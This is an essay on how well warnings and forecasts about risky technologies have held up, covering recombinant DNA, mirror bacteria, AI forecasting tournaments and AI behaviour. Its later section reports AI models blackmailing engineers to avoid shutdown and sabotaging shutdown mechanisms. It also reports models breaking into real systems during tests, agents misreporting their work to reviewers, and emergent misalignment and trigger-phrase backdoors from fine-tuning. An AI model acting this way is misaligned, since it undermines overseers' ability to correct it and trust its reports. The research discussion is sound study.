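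About 140 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed to hold off on the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into binding rules for the laboratories it funded.

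Researchers then tested the dangers they had feared. In a high-containment laboratory, an NIH team gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. The bacteria were far less able to infect the mice than the virus itself. Other work showed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. The NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978 and relaxed them much further over the next few years.

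The fears about ordinary gene-splicing were therefore mostly wrong, and the precautions hindered some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group from Harvard went to a military laboratory in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the rules required strict containment. Contamination ruined the experiment, and the group came home with a rat gene instead. But the rules did not stop the field. The same year, a team that included the company Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin from a chemically synthesized gene, which was subject to looser rules. Patients could buy the insulin by 1982.

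Both sides of the AI dispute can find support in this case. Scientists acted before any harm occurred, as advocates of early preparation want, and then learned from experiments that they could loosen the rules, as advocates of build and learn would expect. The precautions made the experiments less risky while nobody knew whether they were dangerous. The safe outcome doesn't show that the precautions prevented a disaster, because there was probably none to prevent.

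Several things made this easier than it might be with AI. A small number of laboratories could do the work, one agency funded many of them, and companies had barely entered the field. Researchers could also test for the feared harm on mice in a sealed room, without the risk that the bacteria would act differently because they were being observed.

### Mirror life

Many molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, and a few biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them.

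In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They gave their reasons in a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. If mirror bacteria could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, they might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows that they would be safe. They saw no reason to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which could be used in long-lasting drugs.

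Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the scientists who signed, had worked towards a mirror cell herself and gave the work up. In 2025 researchers met in Paris and Manchester to discuss what limits to set, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. The main dispute is about research that could lead to a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make mirror proteins useful for drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory has made mirror versions of important enzymes, has argued against restricting such research because of a distant danger.

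The scientists expected a mirror bacterium to be at least a decade away, and as of 2026 nobody has announced creating one, so it is too early to judge either the forecast or the warning. If the moratorium holds, researchers may never find out whether the organism would have been as dangerous as feared, although they can learn a good deal by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

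The restraint also required little sacrifice, because no industry depended on mirror bacteria, most of the benefits could come from mirror molecules alone, and the scientists spoke up early, when Collingridge thought change was easiest. They could warn early because the chemistry was well understood, even though nobody had seen the organism. The warning is a good example of useful foresight without a precise forecast, but it doesn't show that researchers would give up something they were already selling.

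### Counting false alarms

Stories like these depend on who picks them. A better test would count how many of a large set of early warnings proved false. Hansen and Tickner attempted something close to this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency. The agency's 2001 report had covered only cases where people ignored a warning that proved right. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

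Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They checked each case against the scientific evidence and counted it as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures against a suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

Only four of the 88 cases passed. One was the US response to swine flu in 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them died from side effects. The others were restrictions on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and measures against southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. In another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled.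 In most of the rest, either no government had acted on the alarm or the measure had reduced one risk but raised another.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Their count seriously weakens the case of the critics who supplied the list. Most of the cases came from a handful of books and websites, largely hostile to regulation, and should have been the critics' best examples. Even so, real risks outnumbered confirmed false alarms by about seven to one.

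However, the count doesn't measure how often warnings are false, because the 88 cases are the ones that writers found worth complaining about. To measure that, researchers would need a sample of warnings chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. The agency's missed warnings came from a search for instructive failures, so comparing the two collections doesn't give a ratio of false warnings to missed ones.

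Hansen and Tickner's definition also keeps the number low, because they count only risks that don't exist at all, even though they describe the critics' complaint as being partly about excessive rules for minor risks. They class acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although a US government assessment found that most forests were not known to be suffering. That classification doesn't settle whether the rules cost more than the damage. It is also very hard to show that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its class of those that probably do not cause cancer.

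Counting only the false alarms that led to regulation misses some of the harm that false warnings do. For example, a claim published in 1998 suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. No government banned the vaccine, so the claim doesn't count as a regulatory mistake. But many parents refused the vaccine, and measles came back in places where it had almost disappeared.

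## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Forecasting tournaments avoid the selection problem in Hansen and Tickner's count of false alarms because the organisers set the questions in advance. Several tournaments and surveys about AI have now reached their first deadlines.

### The 2022 tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had an answer. The organisers graded the forecasts on those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the results were about what AI could do. The first three in the table are AI scores on competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts.

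| What AI systems achieved | Probability superforecasters had given it | Probability experts had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, though. Both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

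Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individually, they did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation.

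The most important result for the dispute about AI catastrophe is that participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. If either the participants most worried about AI or the sceptics had been the best forecasters, a government could have given that group's views more weight without having to judge its arguments. So far, the tournament's results haven't shown which of the very different extinction estimates to trust.

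The test was weak, though, because with 38 questions and participants of similar skill, it could easily have missed a modest correlation. The experts, who as a group gave extinction by AI the higher probability, also gave clearly higher probabilities to the four AI results. The Olympiad result alone favours their forecast over the superforecasters' by a factor of nearly four (8.6 ÷ 2.3). Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this treats the results as independent, and they probably all reflect much the same progress in language models. The results are evidence that the experts better understood how fast AI was improving, but they don't show whether the experts also understand what very capable AI would do. The next large batch of answers isn't due until 2030.

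### A one-year survey

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the coming year, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers with the survey's organisers.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
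| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

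The benchmark forecasts were good, except on Cybench. But they were a little easier to make than they appear from the table, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to almost 72% around the time of the survey.

Forecasts of what AI would do outside the benchmarks were worse, with some too low and others too high. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Respondents doubted that models could give beginners real help in making such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives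 these forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

Three quarters of the forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. The group underestimated the AI industry's revenue by almost half, although critics often accuse people with these views of believing the industry's hype. Those who expected the machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so short-term accuracy again did not show whose longer-term view was better.

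### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel of 339 people from industry, universities and policy work how soon AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a famous open problem in mathematics. The question covered the six still unsolved of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The panel receives new questions every month, as Tetlock and Karger (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

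In the August and September round, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of doing this by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Some of the more confident panellists cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems and might need 12 to 18 months. Others preferred the judgement of the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about any of the problems.

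On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing liquids and gases can ever break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* describes the solution, a spiralling vortex in which the equations break down. A group of AI agents produced the proof and checked it in the programming language Lean. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Hassabis had the date nearly right, but a different company solved one of the problems first.

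The panel's question will almost certainly resolve as "no" for 2027, even though 10% seems obviously too low. Dan Mayland explains why in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years after it, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from autumn 2026 therefore can't qualify before autumn 2028. Mayland noticed this in 2025 and gave a 2% chance for 2027, but he gave 40% for 2030, which was twice the panel's median for that year.

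The median expert's 10% will probably get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the question had been only whether a proof would exist by then, the score would have been 0.81. Neither score is a fair grade, since some panellists gave low answers because of the two-year rule and others because they thought AI couldn't do original mathematics.

Other forecasts don't have this complication. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. In a December 2024 survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind, the median answer from more than a thousand AI researchers was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

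AI researchers haven't always underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when it would reach various milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 of those milestones and concluded that the predictions had been "just right" on the whole. But the error over mathematics matters for anyone who plans to start preparing when AI gets close, because people who relied on the 2024 survey would have expected to have thirty years when they had less than two.

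### Forecasts by people who warn

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 looks like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected chatbots to become popular and developers to build larger systems out of many calls to a language model, and both happened. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation, but Meta's program Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. His main social prediction, that AI propaganda would help to split the internet into hostile ideological territories, has mostly not come true so far.

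*AI 2027*, which he and several co-authors published in April 2025, is more specific and so easier to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each measure had changed in reality with how fast it changed in the scenario. If something took twelve months in reality and eight in the scenario, its pace would be 67%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July they raised it to about 75%.

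OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench was far behind, with the best score rising by 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 13. If progress runs at 65% of the predicted pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

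The forecasters graded their own work, and the grade depends on arbitrary choices. If they average the individual predictions instead of the categories, progress in February was at 75% of the scenario's pace. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 104% of the pace their model implied, but at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. Still, the scenario's critics mostly thought it much too fast, and with progress at 65% to 75% of its pace, the scenario was closer to the truth than most forecasts made at the time.

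Naam (2026) replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks are the wrong thing to check. Using data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI, he found that the tasks AI completed 80% of the time were more than a hundred times shorter than *AI 2027* projected. Both findings could be correct. As Epoch AI points out, benchmark tasks tend to be tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves huge amounts of code and many things going on at once. In that case, *AI 2027* was fairly accurate about test scores but much too optimistic about how soon AI could do long research tasks unaided, an ability that the scenario's leap to superintelligence requires.

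### Forecasts by sceptics

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every January since. Many said that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. He was right that the driverless cars many companies had promised for around 2020 would take much longer. But he also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo has offered this to anyone in San Francisco since June 2024. Brooks objects that staff still help the cars remotely, whereas in 2018 "self-driving" meant that a car needed no human help. This difference is real, but passengers still get the service he described.

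He also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counted ChatGPT and similar systems as fulfilling that prediction. This is generous, since they are deep learning systems.

Other sceptics have made worse forecasts about mathematics. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make major advances in the field, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

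In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially against teams of people with simple automated tools, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They gave no date. This prediction is a better test of the sceptical position because it follows from their argument that few real tasks resemble chess.

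### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems with questions about events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have learned the answers in training. Half of the questions are drawn from databases and cover topics such as future share prices. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events.

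In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Overall, it and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute warned that this was better evidence that AI had matched the superforecasters than that it had surpassed them, and that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

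In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the comparison matched improving AI models against a two-year-old record of people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they update their forecasts. It also suspected that the models were copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the market's current price, which can be read as a probability, and an earlier model's answers had matched that price almost perfectly.

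In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested this suspicion on more than 400,000 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had repeated the market price they were shown. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found no entry that demonstrably did better. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without seeing the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, while copying it would have scored about 71. Much of the skill that entrants show on these questions therefore comes from the market price. This applies to the superforecasters too, since they also saw it.

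The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. In the meantime, the forecasting site Metaculus runs a competition that avoids most of Good Judgment's objections. As Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains, ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems in the same few days, can discuss them with one another, and keep their answers hidden from the machines. Metaculus then combines the professionals' forecasts and those of the ten best AI systems, and compares the two teams. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is

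100 × ln(*a*/*h*),

where *a* is the probability that the AI team gave to what happened and *h* is the probability that the human team gave it.

| Season | AI team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the machines did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck. The top four individual forecasters were still human.

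Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting had therefore not failed by December 2026, because AI had at most matched trained humans, not done meaningfully better. But the prediction looks much less likely to hold than when they made it, since AI closed almost the whole gap within a year. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, recount a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver gave AI 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters. Cowen, despite his radical agnosticism, said one or two, and he seems to have been right. The forecaster Robert de Neufville thought in 2025 that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he now also works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

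### Persuasion

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published the study *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. This result would refute a broader prediction that AI would not out-persuade trained humans, but it does not clearly refute theirs. They had argued that most persuasion experiments miss the danger because participants lose nothing by being persuaded. That applies to the contest with the debaters, where people only had to change their minds about a topic. The donations are closer to what they had in mind because giving costs money, but many donors are glad to have given, and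 it would be odd to say that the canvassers' donors had all acted against their own interests.

The study therefore does not settle their exact prediction, but it weakens the reason for believing it. They thought human persuaders were already near the limit of what is possible, and a threefold advantage over professionals suggests they were not, at least for donations. A direct test would have to try to talk people into doing something they would regret, which researchers can ethically do only when the stakes are small.

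### When a trend breaks

Trend extrapolation was as accurate as any forecaster in the 2022 tournament, but it depends on the old rate continuing. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' *pretraining loss* in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence". In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the average logarithmic score of those predictions, so it falls as the predictions improve. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which the models had not seen.

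METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the record the same month in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A forecaster using standard *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used to train it, would have expected a slowdown. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in about seven weeks as someone extending the old trend would have predicted for the whole year.

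Farmer and Lafond's formula doesn't cover this kind of error, because it assumes that the true rate stays the same. The record is limited evidence because it comes from one company and one kind of text, and because forecasters can't tell from a lower loss which new abilities a model will have. But a forecaster with four years of steady data would have had no warning of the change.

Even without a break this large, forecasters have to choose which stretch of a trend to continue. METR also measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, counted in the hours an expert would need. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at tasks of about 24 hours. The long-run trend pointed to less than 20, and she added a few hours in case the faster recent trend held. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated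 AI capabilities (again)* that a new model from Anthropic had already reached about 12 hours, up from five, although the plausible range for the new estimate was 5 to 66 hours.

AI also nearly reached the level forecast by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel months early. In April and May 2026, the panel's experts forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd, who is also on the panel, made a similar mistake in 2025. He was unsure whether the faster progress of the past year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between that trend and the slower one before it, but the faster trend continued.

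Nearly all of these errors were underestimates of progress, so a forecaster could correct for them by expecting faster progress than the usual methods suggest. Relying on this correction for long would be a mistake, because the errors come from only a few years and are far from independent. If progress slowed, the correction would make forecasts worse.

### How much better forecasting could get

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", because the methods that work well on elections and wars keep failing on AI. He says forecasting is also weak on the conditional questions that policymakers need answered, such as how likely a disaster is with and without a given restriction. In a Forecasting Research Institute test in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute now plans to test AI systems on a computer strategy game, which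 researchers can replay from the same point with one decision changed.

AI systems may still become much better forecasters than people. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander tried to estimate how much better. He used a rough scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect knowledge of the future 100. He then imagined that the best possible AI would beat the best humans by as much as some other advance had beaten what came before it. The last column shows the average probability that this AI would assign to an event that does go on to happen, when a good prediction market puts it at 50%.

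| Past advance | AI's score | AI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, a leading team | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to computers | 85 | 62% |

Alexander admits that some of the numbers are guesses. He still finds a gain of 4 to 12 percentage points exciting, because people who consult a market usually already know whether something is likely and want a more exact figure. In the dispute about AI catastrophe, that gain would be small compared with how widely the tournament's experts disagreed.

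He thinks the gain could be far larger on some questions. Sports leagues try to match their teams evenly, so even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong about who wins. But somebody who fully understood AI and economics might be able to say almost with certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Popper would have disagreed, since the answer depends partly on what people discover by then and on what they decide to do about it.

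## What theory predicted about AI behaviour and what experiments found

Predicting when AI will reach some ability is different from predicting how it will behave once it does. Theorists made claims about AI behaviour long before anyone could test them, and researchers can now check several of them against working systems. They have also found behaviour that no theorist had derived.

### Omohundro's chess robot

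In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference on general AI that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. He didn't care what the goal was or how people had built the system. His argument runs roughly as follows:

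1. A system that improves its own software will do better at its goal from then on, so a sufficiently capable system will try to improve itself.
2. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles. A self-improving system will remove such inconsistencies and come to act as if it were maximising a single measure of value.
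3. If that measure changed, the system's future self would work for something else, so it will protect the measure.
4. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so it will try to stop people from switching it off.
5. Space, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will try to get more of them, whoever gets hurt.

The abstract of the underlying paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), adds that these tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted."

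Chess programs now play far better than any human, and none resists being switched off, because they represent nothing except the game. Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can model the effects of their actions on the world, and language models that work as agents come closer to doing this.

In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of the reasoning. One model, whose goal was to serve American interests, wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" and chose to exploit a man's affair. Its reasoning is almost exactly Omohundro's fourth step, which he worked out without knowing anything about language models.

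Kutasov and colleagues explain the behaviour differently. They think Anthropic's safety training had hardly covered agents that use tools, so the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it had learned to expect AIs to act, probably from science fiction. In one of the tests, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A name should make no difference to a system that resists shutdown only because shutdown would keep it from achieving its goal.

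Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite being told to allow the shutdown. A later investigation found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and from incentives to complete the task. If the models misunderstood their instructions, the results don't support Omohundro. But if they resisted shutdown to finish a task, they did what he predicted, because his argument doesn't require a system to value survival for its own sake.

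In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), it blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, one of them a willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task. This fits the general argument better than the specific claim that AI systems will accumulate resources, for which there is less evidence.

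Omohundro correctly anticipated a kind of reasoning that models sometimes produce. Nobody has tested his larger claim, that almost every sufficiently powerful system will develop these drives, because he derived it for systems that redesign themselves. Developers have so far been able to counteract the tendency in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas, where Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved.

### Systems that exploit flawed objectives

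Omohundro also imagined a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its designers tell it to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess. He thought they could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, treated the problem as harder to avoid. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision. They called this *reward hacking*. They drew partly on small cases that had already occurred. In one, an evolutionary program meant to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

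This has probably held up best of the early predictions. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI agents sometimes write up their work in a way that makes reviewers believe the agents accomplished something they didn't. This occasionally happens even when the reviewer has instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. Like the cleaning robot and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, these agents do well on an imperfect measure of what people want.

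Developers could not learn from the 2016 paper how often this would happen or what else would change in a model that learned to cheat. An OpenAI team studied the second question experimentally in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Models that had learned to exploit flaws in real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly malicious.

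### Understanding human values and holding them

An older worry was that nobody could tell a machine what people want in enough detail. Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" describes a genie granting a wish to get your mother out of a burning building. The genie throws her out, because the wish didn't include keeping her unhurt. Nate Soares made the same point in 2017 with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

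Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models are evidence against part of this worry. He distinguished two problems: obtaining a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does, and making an AI care about that function. He held that MIRI's researchers had presented both as hard, and that GPT-4 showed the first to be easier than they had thought, because it usually gives a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome is good.

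The usual reply is that MIRI always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never predicted a lack of understanding. But he argued that GPT-4 does more than understand human values, since an AI that only understood them might lie about them or say nothing. He quoted Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task."

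Barnett seems to be mostly right about what people had predicted. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. This mistake about the order of events was important because if machines had learned to understand language only just before they became superhuman, people would have had no time to use that understanding to make them safe.

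But Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and later experiments show that a model can understand those values and still act against them. The model in Anthropic's test noted that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead anyway. However, when Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, the models that remembered the contents best also tended to blackmail less. Even so, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

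In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) wrote for colleagues at Anthropic that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future systems. He found it a close call whether he would prefer Claude 3 Opus's values or a typical person's, if each set of values were thought through under ideal conditions.

### A result that researchers did not expect

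In 2024 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were studying whether language models can describe behaviour they have learned. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how this work led to an unexpected discovery. The researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o and other models, or trained them further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset had 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained an unlabelled security flaw.

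The fine-tuned model rated its own code 15 out of 100 for security, which was reasonable. When the researchers asked it to rate its alignment with human values, the score was only 40, so they tried harmless questions unrelated to code. Its answers included a claim that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazis, and a recommendation of poison to a user who was tired of her husband. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without this training almost never did. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

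*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts comparison experiments in which the misalignment did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented insecure code as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and what the answers imply about their author seems to matter. Models fine-tuned on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, also gave malicious answers. A model trained to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase was misaligned only when the phrase was present.

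Before publishing, the team tested whether anyone could have predicted this. They gave researchers who didn't know the results a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans's account, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is much better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many claimed to have expected the results, but weaker than scored forecasts would have been.

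Some people had come fairly close to predicting this result. One commentator had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would unpredictably disturb others, but was still surprised. Yudkowsky, who has thought about AI behaviour for longer than almost anyone, said he "wouldn't have called this outcome". He thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are tied together and so might last longer. The computer scientist Maarten Buyl called the same result clear evidence of "a huge problem in AI alignment".

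### Explaining it afterwards

Other researchers soon produced the effect with different data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measures all three. Gupta and colleagues tried harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, to see how much of the effect comes from training on anything odd.

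| Material used for fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code (larger set of questions) | 5.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 26.8% |
| Risky financial advice | 34.5% |
| Extreme sports advice | 27.3% |
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | 5.9% |
| Crude jokes and similar material about excrement | 4.5% |

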